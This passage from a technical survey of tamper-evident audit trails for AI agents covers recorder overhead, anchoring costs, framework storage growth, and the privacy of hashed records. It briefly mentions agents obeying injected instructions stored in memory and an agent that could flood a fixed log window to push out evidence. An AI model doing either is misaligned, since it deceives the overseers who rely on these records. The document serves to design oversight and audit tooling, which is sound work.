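The programming language explains little of the difference in speed, since the three fastest recorders are written in Python and the slower ones include both Rust programs. Saving to a database seems to matter more. Zhou also wrote a Python proxy that enforces the same rules, and it added only 120 microseconds per call, about a quarter of the time the Rust recorder takes to save one record. Presumably the proxy did not wait for a database.

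Signing speed depends on the software. Nguyen and Husain's log entry takes 24 microseconds, including its signature, while the Flight Recorder takes about 26 milliseconds to prepare and sign one transaction. Rajagopalan and Rao's signatures, which are from the same family as the Flight Recorder's, take about 0.1 milliseconds, so most of the 26 milliseconds probably comes from the software around the signature. Sello's receipts take longer than a plain signed entry partly because the service also encrypts each one with the owner's public key.

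Slower recorders write records to disk, where they survive a crash. Records held only in memory are lost if the machine crashes, and an investigator may need the last few from before the crash. The fastest figures therefore understate the delay when each record must be written to disk before the agent may act. A reasonable estimate is about one millisecond per record, or two for an action recorded both before and after.

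The table is a poor guide for choosing between recorders because no two of them ran the same workload on the same machine, and each developer tested their own prototype.

### Where the overhead matters

The next table compares some of these times with three things an agent might do: wait two seconds for a model, wait 100 milliseconds for a network service, or run a local tool that takes one millisecond.

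| Added step | Time | Share of model call | Share of network call | Share of local tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight Recorder, median | 0.048 ms | 0.002% | 0.05% | 5% |
| ATI, all checks | 0.174 ms | 0.009% | 0.2% | 17% |
| Sello receipt | 0.454 ms | 0.02% | 0.5% | 45% |
| PunkGo, action that changes something | 1.27 ms | 0.06% | 1.3% | 127% |
| Check by a language model, fastest case | 150 ms | 7.5% | 150% | 15,000% |

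The overhead in the last column usually matters little, because an agent normally consults its model before each tool call, so even PunkGo's 1.27 milliseconds come after seconds of waiting. It becomes noticeable when an agent writes a script that calls a tool thousands of times with no model call in between. A script that reads 10,000 small files at one millisecond each runs for ten seconds, and the Flight Recorder prototype would add 3.5 seconds at its average of 0.35 milliseconds per call. An operator could record the whole script as one event with a hash of its output, but the log would no longer show which files the script read and when.

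A recorder shared by many agents can also fall behind. A thousand agents that each act every two seconds produce 500 records a second, about 100 more than PunkGo can save. The backlog would keep growing, and agents that wait for their receipts would soon be waiting for minutes. Zhang suggests saving records in batches, which would raise the limit but leave the newest records unsaved for longer. In Zhou's test, the overhead grew roughly in line with the number of records, from 7 milliseconds for five agents to 30 for twenty, but the test used simulated tools on one machine. Nguyen and Husain did not test heavy load and make no claims about it.

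The benchmarks also don't cover large outputs. The events in the Flight Recorder's test were a few hundred bytes long, while a real agent may read a 50-megabyte log file. A processor that hashes one gigabyte a second needs 50 milliseconds for such a file, about a thousand times the Flight Recorder's median, and encrypting it adds more time. The artificial runs were also short. The longest, by Nakrani, had 100,000 events. Nakrani describes the time per event as effectively constant, although it rose from 27 to 39 microseconds.

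*Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026) proposes that overhead is acceptable if the delay at the 95th percentile does not exceed 5% of the tool's median running time. Mandato is a proxy that checks each tool call against a signed authorization and records the decision. Racioppi is still building it and has published a test plan but no results. PunkGo's 95th percentile for running a command is 1.8 milliseconds, so it would meet the target only for tools that take at least 36 milliseconds. Most network services take that long, but a quick file read does not. The 95th percentile also does not reflect a pause at every hundredth event, so the Flight Recorder could pass whether it stopped for 30 milliseconds or a full second.

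### Waiting for another computer

None of these benchmarks measures the latency of a remote signing service, a timestamping authority or a real public log. These services provide much of the protection that a local recorder cannot. For example, an operator might keep the signing key in a cloud key service so that an intruder on the agent's machine cannot copy it, but every signature then requires a network request.

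Rajagopalan and Rao put network operations at 50 to 500 milliseconds, and Zhou gives the same range for a typical call to an outside tool. If a remote signature takes that long, signing each of 1,000 actions adds between 50 seconds and more than eight minutes to the run. Signing every hundredth action adds between half a second and five seconds. A key service in the same data center could be much faster, so an operator should measure the signing delay before deciding how often to sign.

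Public logs can take longer because some of them collect entries into batches before adding them to the tree. Figuera cites the second version of Rekor, a public log for software signatures, as an example. Figuera did not measure the delay, since it depends on the log's operator. Figuera recommends submitting receipts in the background, so that the service answers the agent immediately and the proof that the log has accepted the receipt follows later.

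*NovaFabric* (2026) describes a recorder that only hashes events and appends them to a local buffer on the agent's machine. A separate collector signs them in batches, because the designers consider signatures and trusted timestamps too slow to produce while the agent waits. If the collector is unreachable and the buffer fills up, the recorder drops or summarizes events to avoid delaying the agent, and reports how complete the record is. An attacker could exploit this by filling the buffer on purpose.

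A receipt submitted in the background is also unprotected until it arrives. If the service crashes first, the receipt may be lost even though the action has already happened. It therefore makes sense to wait for confirmation before a bank transfer, where hardly anyone would notice an extra half second, but the same delay before every file read would make a coding agent much slower.

### Anchoring fees

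Public blockchains charge for each transaction. On Ethereum, the fee depends on how much computation the transaction needs, measured in units called gas, and on the current price per unit. Users quote that price in gwei, billionths of an ether, Ethereum's currency. Layer-2 chains are cheaper because they process transactions themselves and settle them on Ethereum in batches.

Bindschaedler and colleagues sent 100 anchors to Base Sepolia, the test network of a layer-2 chain called Base. Each anchor used 91,800 gas on average. To estimate the fees, they assumed a gas price of 30 gwei on Ethereum and 0.01 gwei on a layer-2 chain, with ether at $2,500. For a log of 100,000 events, this gives:

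| Events per epoch | Anchors | Fees on Ethereum | Fees on a layer-2 chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10,000 | $68,850 | $22.95 |
| 50 | 2,000 | $13,770 | $4.59 |
| 100 | 1,000 | $6,885 | $2.30 |
| 500 | 200 | $1,377 | $0.46 |
| 1,000 | 100 | $689 | $0.23 |

The Ethereum fee for epochs of 100 events works out as follows:

91,800 gas × 30 gwei = 2,754,000 gwei = 0.002754 ether

0.002754 ether × $2,500 = $6.885 per anchor

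$6.885 × 1,000 anchors = $6,885

In the table, only the gas use was measured. The layer-2 fees are 3,000 times lower because the table assumes a gas price 3,000 times lower, so it is not independent evidence of how fees on the two chains compare. Gas prices change constantly, and at 3 gwei instead of 30, the same anchors would cost $689 on Ethereum. The estimate also leaves out the charge that layer-2 chains such as Base add for posting their data to Ethereum. An operator should repeat the calculation with current prices and include that charge.

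Even so, the difference in fees is large enough to decide which chain to use in most cases. At one event a second, 100,000 events take about 28 hours. An agent that kept this pace for a year and anchored once every hundred events would pay about $2.2 million on Ethereum and $724 on the layer-2 chain. Many operators could afford the layer-2 fees to protect one agent's log, but few would pay the Ethereum fees.

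Operators with many agents can save money by sharing anchors. If a company combines the latest roots of 1,000 agents under a single Merkle root and anchors only that, it pays for one anchor instead of a thousand. Each inclusion proof grows by ten hashes, or 320 bytes. At the assumed prices, anchoring the whole company's logs on Ethereum once an hour would cost about $60,000 a year, but an intruder would have up to an hour to rewrite recent records. Hourly anchors on the layer-2 chain would cost about $20 a year, so the company could afford to anchor every minute.

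Ethereum adds a new block only every twelve seconds, so paying for an anchor every ten seconds, as in the first row of the table, would not reliably protect records within ten seconds. Layer-2 chains are faster, but many of them rely on a single sequencer, a server that decides the order of transactions. If the sequencer fails or rejects an anchor, the recorder can submit it through Ethereum at Ethereum's prices. An operator who chooses a cheaper layer-2 chain should keep some money in reserve for this.

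Timestamping authorities and transparency logs may be cheaper than either kind of chain. Bindschaedler and colleagues rate the cost per event as low for both and medium for a blockchain, but they did not test the authorities or logs or give prices for them.

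## Measurements of storage growth

The records in an audit trail are small, about half a kilobyte per event in the prototypes that developers have measured. Payloads are larger, and much of their volume comes from software that saves the same text repeatedly. In the largest study of agent storage, one framework left almost sixteen times as much data on disk as another for the same correct answers. An operator can remove most of the duplication without losing content. Sampling and deletion reduce storage further, but they also remove evidence available to the auditor.

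### Bytes per record

Bindschaedler and colleagues measured 272 bytes per event for their plain JSON log and 512 for the complete Flight Recorder. Most of the increase seems to come from the fuller description of each event. Adding fields for policy checks, approvals and delegation, and switching to CBOR, raised the size to 476 bytes. The hash chain then added one byte, presumably because the new format already had a field for the link, and the Merkle tree added 35.

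A Sello receipt takes 467 bytes however much the agent sent or received, because it contains only hashes of the input and output. According to Figuera, the description of the action takes 234 bytes, or 282 when encrypted, and the header takes 112. The signature and some encoding make up the rest. The stand-in for a public log returned a 253-byte proof, so an owner who keeps both the receipt and the proof needs 720 bytes per call.

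*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes a recorder that writes an entry for each tool call, and also when the harness loads a web page into the model's context, shortens the conversation history, or saves something to the agent's long-term memory. Across 20,000 test entries, the average size was 524 bytes, and averages by entry type ranged from 421 to 711 bytes.

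Records could be much smaller. In *Agent-Native Telemetry*, He and Yu (2026) encoded monitoring data from web services in several formats. One record took 512 bytes as OpenTelemetry JSON, 149 in a common binary format and 18 in their own, which replaces repeated names with short numbers and leaves out field labels. They sign records in batches of 256, which adds about half a byte per record. An agent's audit record cannot shrink quite that far if it contains a payload hash, which takes 32 bytes and does not compress, but 50 or 60 bytes should be possible.

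### Records and payloads for a fleet of agents

Whether such savings matter depends on the number of events and the size of their payloads. *AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) provides the best public data on both, from the logs of coding agents that run on GitHub's servers. Its 63.0 GB of log entries cover 635,886 sessions and 28.5 million tool calls, or about 99 KB per session and 2.2 KB per tool call, including prompts, the model's reasoning and the tools' output. The files are in Parquet, a format that usually compresses data, so the same logs would be larger as plain text.

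Suppose a company's agents complete 10,000 tasks a day with 50 tool calls each, close to the average of 45.6 in the GitHub data. The recorder writes one 512-byte record per call, and the company deletes nothing for a year. If the agents operate a computer through its screen, the harness also saves one 500 KB screenshot per call. That size is consistent with Shah and Kathrotia, who expect the screenshots from a thousand steps to take hundreds of megabytes to gigabytes.

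| What the company keeps | Size per call | Per day | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records | 512 bytes | 256 MB | 93 GB |
| Payloads, text only | 2.2 KB | 1.1 GB | 402 GB |
| Payloads, screenshots | 500 KB | 250 GB | 91 TB |

He and Yu quote $0.50 per gigabyte for loading logs into Amazon's CloudWatch service. At that price, a year of records costs about $47, a year of text payloads $200 and a year of screenshots $45,600. The compact format could save the company about $40 a year, which is too little to justify giving up records that an investigator can read without special software.

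The estimate is more sensitive to what counts as an event. *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of almost 18,000 sessions in which developers worked with coding agents, contains about 111 tool calls per session but 644 logged events, because its logs also include progress messages, tool results and reasoning. Recording every event would produce 3.3 GB a day for the fleet instead of 256 MB. Other agents produce fewer events. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) reports that a typical run has tens to a few hundred logged steps and gives an example with 64.

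### What eight frameworks leave on disk

The text payloads in the table are calculated as if the harness saves each prompt and output about once. Many agent frameworks, the software libraries developers use to build harnesses, save them far more often. *The Hidden Footprint* (Yu, Gui and colleagues, 2026) measured this with AgentFootprint, a benchmark that covers eight frameworks and 1,061 runs. Each run started in an empty, isolated environment, and the benchmark compared the files on disk before and after.

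These are ordinary files, such as message histories, checkpoints and debug logs, which frameworks write so developers can resume or debug a session. They are not cryptographic trails, and Yu and colleagues did not test whether anyone could alter them unnoticed. They still matter for audit trails because an operator who wants to keep the payloads that were hashed will often get them from these files.

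In the main test, an agent received ten documents of about 60 KB each and answered five questions that required it to reread some of them. All eight frameworks used the same model and tools, and each used the settings that its documentation recommends for saving sessions. Yu and colleagues ran ten such tasks three times each. Separately, they replayed one fixed sequence of model responses and tool calls through seven of the frameworks, so that any difference in size came from how the framework saves data.

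| Framework | Correct answers | Data left per task | Data left per byte of tool output, same replayed run |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 100% | 5.10 MB | 3.24 |
| AutoGen | 86% | 2.49 MB | 3.04 |
| InfiAgent | 100% | 2.12 MB | 6.86 |
| Agno | 99.3% | 1.15 MB | 2.21 |
| LlamaIndex | 100% | 0.93 MB | 1.03 |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | 100% | 0.33 MB | 1.16 |
| CrewAI | 100% | 0.32 MB | 3.42 |
| SmolAgents | 100% | 0 | not tested |

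Among the frameworks that answered everything correctly and saved any data, LangGraph saved the most, 15.7 times as much as CrewAI, which saved the least. In the replay, the largest amount was 6.7 times the smallest. The frameworks ranked differently there because the replayed run was short. InfiAgent writes the most in short runs because it keeps several parallel logs, while LangGraph's checkpoints become large only as the conversation gets longer.

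CrewAI is a weak comparison for an auditor because its files do not show what the model received at each step. Yu and colleagues could rebuild the conversation behind all 194 recorded model calls for LangGraph, AutoGen, InfiAgent, Agno, LlamaIndex and the OpenAI Agents SDK. The OpenAI Agents SDK needed 0.33 MB for this and LangGraph needed 5.10 MB, still a 15-fold difference. When they changed LangGraph to keep only its newest checkpoint, it needed 0.31 MB and the conversation remained complete. LlamaIndex also needed 0.31 MB after the same change.

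So a complete conversation takes up about the same space in three unrelated frameworks, and most of LangGraph's 5.10 MB consists of earlier copies. Those copies let a developer return to an earlier state, and let an investigator compare successive versions if someone has rewritten the history. If only the newest version is on disk, a rewritten history looks like an original one unless a trail holds hashes of the earlier versions.

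Five of the frameworks can turn saving off entirely. With saving off, they left nothing on disk and performed about as well, so a company that only wants finished tasks has no reason to keep these files.

### Why storage grows almost with the square of the steps

Some frameworks save the entire conversation again after every step. Suppose each round of a task adds b bytes to the conversation. The saved copy then takes b bytes after the first round, 2b after the second and Tb after round T, and the total is

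b + 2b + 3b + … + Tb = b × T(T + 1) / 2

If each of T rounds adds b bytes, a framework that saves the full history every round needs about half of b × T² bytes for long runs, so doubling the number of rounds quadruples the storage. A framework that appends only the new data needs b × T bytes.

To measure this growth, Yu and colleagues had agents reread a 2 KB status file for 25, 50, 100 and 200 rounds. They describe the results with a growth exponent α, where

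storage ≈ constant × T^α

Doubling the number of rounds doubles the storage when the exponent α is 1 and quadruples it when α is 2. The exponent was 1.95 for AutoGen, 1.88 for LlamaIndex and 1.74 for LangGraph, which all save the full history at every step. The other four frameworks that save anything had exponents between 0.73 and 1.20.

After 200 rounds, LangGraph had stored 323 MB on disk. Appending the file's content once per round would have taken 0.4 MB, and by the formula above, saving the accumulated copies after every round would have taken about 40 MB. LangGraph stored about eight times that much, probably because it saves several checkpoints per round and the conversation contains more than the file. AutoGen stored 102 MB. InfiAgent, Agno and CrewAI, with exponents between 0.98 and 1.20, stored between 1.4 and 36.4 MB.

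The exponents describe only this task and are a poor basis for forecasts. LangGraph's storage grew roughly fivefold between 50 and 100 rounds but only about twofold between 100 and 200. Yu and colleagues suspect that LangGraph consolidates old checkpoints at some point. After 1,000 rounds, LangGraph's storage would be about 5.3 GB if it followed the exponent of 1.74, but 1.6 GB if the slower growth continued.

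The growth exponent, like the total size, depends on the settings. LlamaIndex stored 56 MB after 200 rounds when it kept every snapshot, but the newest snapshot alone took up 645 KB, and its size grew in proportion to the number of rounds.

Storage also grows across tasks in long-lived agents. Yu and colleagues ran ten identical tasks in LangGraph, once in ten separate sessions and once in a single continuing session. The separate sessions took up 5.8 MB in total and the continuing session took up 95.2 MB, because each new task saved the history of all the earlier ones again.

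*Hearsay* (2026), a study of outside auditing for coding agents, found similar duplication in other software. Two of its three agents, SWE-agent and mini-SWE-agent, rewrite their whole log file at every step. An outside recorder that copied every version stored 7.61 times as much data as the agents' own final records. When the recorder stored each version only from the point where it first differed from the previous one, this fell to 1.95 times.

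A cryptographic trail would add little to such totals. If the 200-round task produced two 512-byte records per round, the trail would take up 205 KB, less than a thousandth of LangGraph's 323 MB.

### Sizes in production and in public submissions

Yu and colleagues also measured a company's InfiAgent system for preparing supply-chain quotes. Among the eight tasks they examined in detail, the median task left 715 KB of data, but the 90th percentile was 81 MB. With so few tasks, that percentile depends on one or two very large ones, so it is better evidence that such tasks occur than of how often they do.

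The largest of the eight tasks left 131 MB of data. The finished documents took up 2.6 MB and copies of the input about 49 MB. Most of the remaining 79 MB was raw traces and runtime logs. Across all eight tasks, traces and logs made up 66% of the data, and saved conversations made up 1%. A company could therefore keep the conversations for years and delete the debug logs after a few weeks, as long as the conversations contain everything an auditor would ask for.

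The operator reported a total of about 56 GB after some 1,000 rounds of work. Yu and colleagues could not audit this figure, and the operator's rounds are not equivalent to the tasks in their benchmark. At the same average, 10,000 rounds would produce about 560 GB in a day.

The spread among public logs is even wider. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark in which coding agents fix real software bugs, and teams publish their agents' logs with the results. In the 108 submissions that Yu and colleagues could compare, the average log per bug ranged from 6.6 KB to 10.6 MB, a 1,617-fold difference. Agents with larger logs did not fix detectably more bugs. Part of the spread in log size reflects what teams chose to publish, so it does not measure how much data the agents stored locally.

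### Storing identical content once

Content-addressed storage files each piece of data under its own hash, so identical pieces are stored only once. *Memorix* (2026) applies this idea to agents' project files and lists earlier systems that work this way, including Git, the version-control program most software developers use.

Suppose the payment agent downloads a 50 KB sanctions list before each of 100 payments, and the publisher updates the list once, after the 60th payment. Saving every download takes 5 MB. A content-addressed store hashes each download and keeps one copy per distinct hash, so it stores two files totaling 100 KB. The first 60 records point to one file and the other 40 to the second.

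Content-addressed storage suits an audit trail because the trail's records already contain hashes that prove the payloads are unchanged. The same hash can serve as a payload's address in the store, so the record needs no additional field.

To test the savings, Yu and colleagues wrote a program of about 300 lines that moves every piece of text or data above 1 KB into such a store and compresses it. Over 70 runs, it shrank the frameworks' files by factors of 4.8 (OpenAI Agents SDK) to 32.7 (AutoGen). LangGraph's files went from 5.10 MB to 0.50 MB. Every conversation they could rebuild before was still complete afterward. For the fleet above, a tenfold reduction would cut LangGraph's 51 GB a day to about 5 GB.

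If the harness adds the download time to each copy of the sanctions list, all 100 copies have different hashes and such a store keeps every one. LangGraph's checkpoints also differ slightly from one another, which limits the saving. Splitting large payloads into smaller blocks helps, because only the block containing the time changes.

Encryption can also prevent a store from keeping a single copy of identical payloads. The Flight Recorder can encrypt each payload with its own key so that an auditor can open one without the others. Identical lists then become different ciphertexts, and a store that holds only ciphertexts cannot match them. Using the same key for identical payloads would restore the storage saving, but anyone who received the key for one event could then read the same content wherever else it appears.

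The conversion must also reproduce the original bytes. For JSON files and databases, Yu and colleagues checked that the restored data had the same content, which was enough for their purpose. But a file with the same content in a different order has a different hash. If a recorder hashes LangGraph's database file before the conversion, the restored file could fail the check even though nobody tampered with it. A recorder avoids this by hashing each payload in canonical form before any framework or storage system repackages it.

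Finally, 60 payments share one copy of the first version of the sanctions list, so a disk error that destroys it would leave all of them without their evidence. Some of the space saved by sharing should therefore be used for a second copy on another machine.

Deduplication in the file system is no substitute for deduplicating the texts themselves. LangGraph's database held the same content about twelve times over, but Yu and colleagues found almost no repeated blocks in the raw file. The database splits long texts across its pages at different points each time, so the copies do not line up. A program has to extract the texts from the database before it can find the copies.

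### Compression and cold storage

Compression shrinks the files further. Yu and colleagues estimate that a strong general-purpose compressor would reduce LangGraph's 5.10 MB to about 0.04 MB, and each of the seven frameworks' files to between 0.02 and 0.05 MB. Compression works this well because it also finds passages that are similar but not identical.

Compressing payloads together in one archive loses no content, but an auditor has to unpack the whole archive to read a single event. Compressing each payload separately would avoid this but lose most of the saving, which comes from repetition between payloads. One archive per session or per day is a reasonable compromise. The recorder should hash payloads before compressing them, so the operator can change compressors later without invalidating the records. It must also compress before encrypting, because encrypted data does not compress.

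With cold storage, the operator moves old payloads to cheaper media that take longer to read and keeps the small records on ordinary disks. In the fleet example, 93 GB of records a year would remain immediately searchable while terabytes of screenshots moved to the archive. An auditor could still follow the sequence of actions immediately, but she would have to wait for the payloads she needed.

The greater danger is that nobody notices a damaged archive until a dispute arises. The operator can easily check for damage every month by retrieving a few hundred random payloads, hashing them and comparing the results with the recorded hashes. This detects widespread damage but will probably miss a single lost file.

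These lossless methods are usually enough for text. The fleet's text payloads cost about $200 a year to load even without deduplication, so discarding some of them would save very little. Lossless methods are less likely to be enough for screenshots, large files, and frameworks that save the whole history at every step and whose settings the operator cannot change.

### What sampling and selective recording miss

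Any method that discards information leaves some later question unanswerable. He and Yu prove this by noting that if two different histories lead to the same summary, nobody can tell from the summary which one happened. An operator therefore has to guess in advance which questions an investigator will ask.

Sampling is a poor way to record rare events. If a company keeps one session in ten, it has a 90% chance of losing a single harmful session. A recurring fault is easier to catch, but it must occur in 22 sessions before the chance of keeping at least one of them reaches 90%. Sampling individual events at the same rate is worse. To explain a prompt injection, an investigator needs both the document the agent read and the action that followed, and the chance that both were kept is 1%.

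*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) advises companies to keep all of an agent's logs at least until its introduction is complete, and to have experts read a regular sample. This sampling reduces reading time but not storage. If a company must also discard payloads, it can keep a record of every event and have an outside auditor draw the sample before it deletes the remaining payloads. The auditor draws the sample because an operator could leave out the sessions that look bad.

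Another approach is to record only risky actions, but they are difficult to recognize. In the data from Richards and colleagues, 37.4% of tool calls were shell interactions, and a shell command can do anything from listing a folder to deleting a database. Another 39.9% were file operations, which include edits as well as harmless reads. Even if the recorder skipped all file operations and all calls for setup and progress reports, it would still write 46% of the records. The fleet would save less than 140 MB a day.

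Shah and Kathrotia planted faults in 120 runs to test how much a narrow log misses. The faults included an injected instruction that the agent saved to memory and obeyed later, and an old approval that the agent used twice. They could find 16.7% of the faults from a log of tool calls alone and 98.3% from their full set of records. The test favors their design, since they planted many of the faults in steps that a log of tool calls does not cover. It still shows why the trail should include what the agent reads, because the cause of a harmful action is often something the agent read earlier.

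As a compromise, He and Yu propose that each machine hold bulky diagnostic text temporarily and save it permanently only if something changes or a check fails. This works for crashes, which are noticeable right away, but less well for agents. Huo and colleagues point out that an agent's wrong decision at step 7 may not cause visible trouble until step 50. By then the machine may have discarded the text from step 7.

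The harness can also shorten payloads before it saves them. *Contextual Memory Virtualisation* (2026) describes a tool that removes raw tool outputs and images from a session, so that the model has less to reread, and keeps the messages between user and agent. This is sensible for the model's working copy, but if the company archived only this version, it would lose the web page with the injected instruction and keep the agent's account of what it did.

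### What a hash proves after its payload is gone

The tracing tool in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) can save a prompt's SHA-256 hash and a short preview instead of the full text. Other systems keep the payload for a while and then delete it. In both cases, the trail ends up with hashes of data that the operator no longer has.

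Erasing payloads leaves the chain intact, because they were never part of it. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that checks agents' permissions, erases payloads when their retention period ends but keeps every row of the log, marks the affected rows and adds an entry for the erasure. An auditor can still verify the whole sequence and see what the system decided in each case.

Suppose the payment agent's payloads are gone and a customer claims that the agent never checked a certain payee. The auditor can establish from the records that the agent called the screening tool before the transfer and that the payload had a particular hash, but she cannot read the payee's name from the hash. If the screening company kept its own copy of the request, she can hash that copy and compare the result with the recorded hash. A match settles the question, but the copy must be identical to the original payload,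 byte for byte.

Without a surviving copy, the hash shows only that the recorder once committed to some data, not that the data was a meaningful request or that the name in it was correct. If the record has a field for the tool's answer, such as "clear", the auditor still has that answer but cannot check it against the full output. Before deleting data, operators should therefore decide which facts belong in the record itself. The amount of a payment and the result of a check take up only a few dozen bytes, but they remain visible for as long as the record does.

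The log entry for an erasure also helps an auditor judge whether a missing payload was deleted on schedule or somebody destroyed evidence. Scheduled deletion is more credible if the log shows that the system erased all payloads from March on the same day in September, in line with a published rule. If only three payloads from March are missing, the auditor has reason to ask about them.

### Closing old logs

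An operator may eventually also want to delete the records. In a single hash chain, this causes a problem because the oldest remaining record points to one that no longer exists. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) requires operators to keep enough of the chain for verification but lets them choose the method.

Operators of certificate logs set up separate logs for different ranges of expiry dates. When every certificate in a log has expired, browsers no longer need the log and its operator can shut it down. An agent's trail can be split the same way, with one log per day or month. At the end of each period, the recorder computes a final root, anchors it, and writes it into the first record of the next log. The recorder can then delete the whole old log and keep its root. One 32-byte root per day adds up to less than 12 KB a year.

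*Springdrift* (2026), a system for running agents over long periods, starts a new log file every day and deletes none of them. By contrast, the hosting platform Agentverse gives developers only a window of recent log entries and no searchable history, according to *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (2026). A developer who learns of a problem after its entries have left the window has no record of it to investigate. If the window holds a fixed number of entries, an agent could also push out evidence by producing many harmless entries.

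After a log is deleted, its root can be used to verify an individual event only if someone kept the record and its inclusion proof. For a day with 500,000 records, the proof takes 19 hashes, or 608 bytes. A customer who received the record and proof at the time of a payment can check them against the anchored root years later, even if the company has deleted everything else. Operators who plan to delete logs should therefore hand out these proofs first.

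Choosing when to close a log is harder for agents than for certificates, which have expiry dates. An agent may save a sentence from a web page to its memory in January and act on it in June. Shah and Kathrotia conclude that a company must keep the conversation that produced a memory for as long as the memory exists. If the January log is gone by June, an investigator can see that the agent relied on a memory but not where the memory came from. Before closing a log, the operator would have to search the agents' memories for any from that period, and either keep the source or delete the memory too.

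## What the records expose, and how it can be limited or erased

To find out whether the payment agent screened the right payee, an auditor needs the payee's name, the tool's output and the prompt that started the transfer. A coding agent's payloads may contain database passwords, customers' emails and unreleased source code. Ordinary tracing tools store all of this as readable text. Zhou examined 10,796 OpenTelemetry traces from an Nvidia research assistant and found that the format stores complete inputs and outputs, which anyone with access to the storage can read.

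Most audit trails store only a hash of this content in their records, and Sharif's draft requires this. Hashing hides long, unpredictable text well, but short or predictable values are easy to recover.

### Guessing what a hash stands for

Nobody can run SHA-256 backward, but an attacker can hash guesses until one matches. Suppose an agent looks up a customer by a nine-digit identity number, such as a US Social Security number, and the record contains the hash of the lookup's arguments. There are at most a billion such numbers. The attacker writes each one into the tool's argument format, hashes it and compares the result with the record. An RTX 5090, a graphics processor sold for gaming, computes about 26.8 billion SHA-256 hashes a second, so trying every number takes

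1,000,000,000 ÷ 26,800,000,000 per second ≈ 0.037 seconds

More expensive hardware would not help. The same processor beat two data-center chips at this kind of work, according to Tom's Hardware's *Tests show $30,000 AI GPUs are terrible password crackers*. A single processor core computing a million hashes a second would need about 17 minutes.

Canonical serialization makes the attack easier because each number has only one correct form in bytes. The record usually shows the tool's name, which the attacker can use to work out which format to try.

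A longer payload is safer only if the attacker doesn't already know most of it. If a payment's arguments are one of 10,000 known payees and an amount up to £10,000, specified to the penny, the graphics processor can try all ten billion combinations in less than half a second. It can try every eight-character password made of lowercase letters and digits in under two minutes. A long email in the customer's own words is practically impossible to guess, but an attacker who already has a copy can confirm that the agent read it.

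Plain hashes also reveal repetition. If the same hash appears in forty records, the agent sent the same arguments forty times, and an attacker who works out the arguments in one record knows them in all forty.

Sharif's draft uses plain SHA-256 to hash inputs, outputs, tool parameters and delegated tasks, and its example log shows how recognizable such hashes are. The input hash of the sanctions check begins 9f86d081884c7d65, as does the hash of the word "test", and the hash of the agent's reasoning is that of the digit 1. These are placeholders, but anyone who has seen the two hashes before can recognize what was hashed.

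*AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026), another IETF draft, creates a more serious exposure. The harness removes sensitive values before it signs a record and leaves a "redaction receipt" for each, containing the field name and the plain SHA-256 hash of the original value. Records of payments, credit decisions and access to regulated data must contain at least one such receipt. The redacted values are often short and have a fixed format, which an attacker can infer from the field name. Because the last digit of a 16-digit card number is a check digit, there are only 10¹⁵ candidates, which the graphics processor can hash in about ten hours. An attacker who knows the first six digits, which identify the issuer, needs only 0.037 seconds.

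### Adding a secret random value

Adding a secret random value before hashing defeats this attack. For each payload m, the harness generates 32 random bytes, r, and records

c = SHA-256(r ‖ m)

Cryptographers call c a commitment. An attacker who tries a nine-digit number now also has to guess r, which has 2²⁵⁶ possible values. The operator can't later claim a different payload, because finding another r and m with the same hash would mean breaking SHA-256. To prove what the payload m was, the operator gives the auditor r and m, and the auditor recomputes c.

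The operator has to keep r secret and store it for as long as the payload may matter, so r should be encrypted together with the payload and kept out of the record. Websites that hash passwords usually store the random value, called a salt, next to the hash. This prevents attackers from using precomputed tables of hashes, but an attacker who can read the salt can still try a billion numbers in a moment. For the fleet with 500,000 tool calls a day, the random values take up 16 MB a day or 5.8 GB a year, about 6% of the space its records need.

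A keyed hash, such as HMAC, needs only one secret for the whole log. In its *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026), the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, describes both keyed hashes and commitments as ways to protect data. But under one key, the same payload always gives the same output, so anyone reading the log can tell when a payload repeats. An auditor also needs the key to check even one payload, and can then use it to test guesses against every other record.

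Commitments make records harder for outsiders to check. The screening company can no longer settle a dispute just by hashing its own copy of the request. It also needs r, and an operator who fears the result can claim to have lost r. The harness can prevent this by sending r to the screening company along with the request. Identical payloads also get different commitments, so a content-addressed store needs a separate hash to find duplicates, and the operator has to protect that hash from guessing too.

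### Redaction and its misses

Some recorders keep a readable summary of each payload with sensitive parts removed. Help Net Security's *Halo-record* describes a small open-source package by Brian Kuan that hashes the values in each call and adds a summary, which it redacts by matching patterns for common secrets and personal data. Such patterns typically look for text formatted like a US Social Security number or an email address, or for the prefix of a known type of access key.

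Patterns work well for values with a fixed format. They miss a medical diagnosis, an unannounced merger, or a sentence such as "the password is my daughter's name and birth year". They can also miss a known format if a tool returns it in a different encoding, splits it across two outputs or shows it in a screenshot. Patterns also match values they shouldn't, such as a nine-digit order number that looks like an identity number, and removing it may delete the detail the auditor needs.

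Help Net Security reports no miss rate for halo-record, but even a good filter would let many secrets into a large log. If 1% of the fleet's calls contain a secret and the filter catches 95% of them, 250 calls a day still put a secret in the log. An operator can estimate the miss rate for its own agents by planting a few hundred fake secrets in test runs and counting how many reach the records.

Sensitive data missed in a summary is hard to remove if the summary is part of the record, because removing the data changes the record's hash. The harness should therefore store summaries with the payloads, where the operator can fix them later. Free-text fields in the record carry the same risk. Sharif's format requires a readable message for every error, which could easily be "no account found for" followed by a customer's email address.

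Passwords need a different solution. The harness can give the agent a placeholder and insert the real password only when it runs the command, after writing the record. This keeps the password out of the prompt, the payload and the log, as long as the tool's output does not repeat it.

### What encrypted records still reveal

Figuera's Sello encrypts most of each receipt, including the hashes of the agent's input and output, so outsiders cannot test guesses against them. But anyone who reads the public log can see which key the service signed with, the address of the log, and a reference to the agent's authorization token. A registry lists which service each key belongs to. The token reference is the SHA-256 hash of the token, so all receipts for the same token have the same reference.

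Suppose a person's agent uses the same token at her bank, a fertility clinic and a divorce lawyer's office. An outsider who reads the log sees that some agent called all three services, but not whose agent it was. The bank received the token along with the customer's account details, so it can hash the token, search the log and find out that her agent also contacted the clinic and the lawyer.

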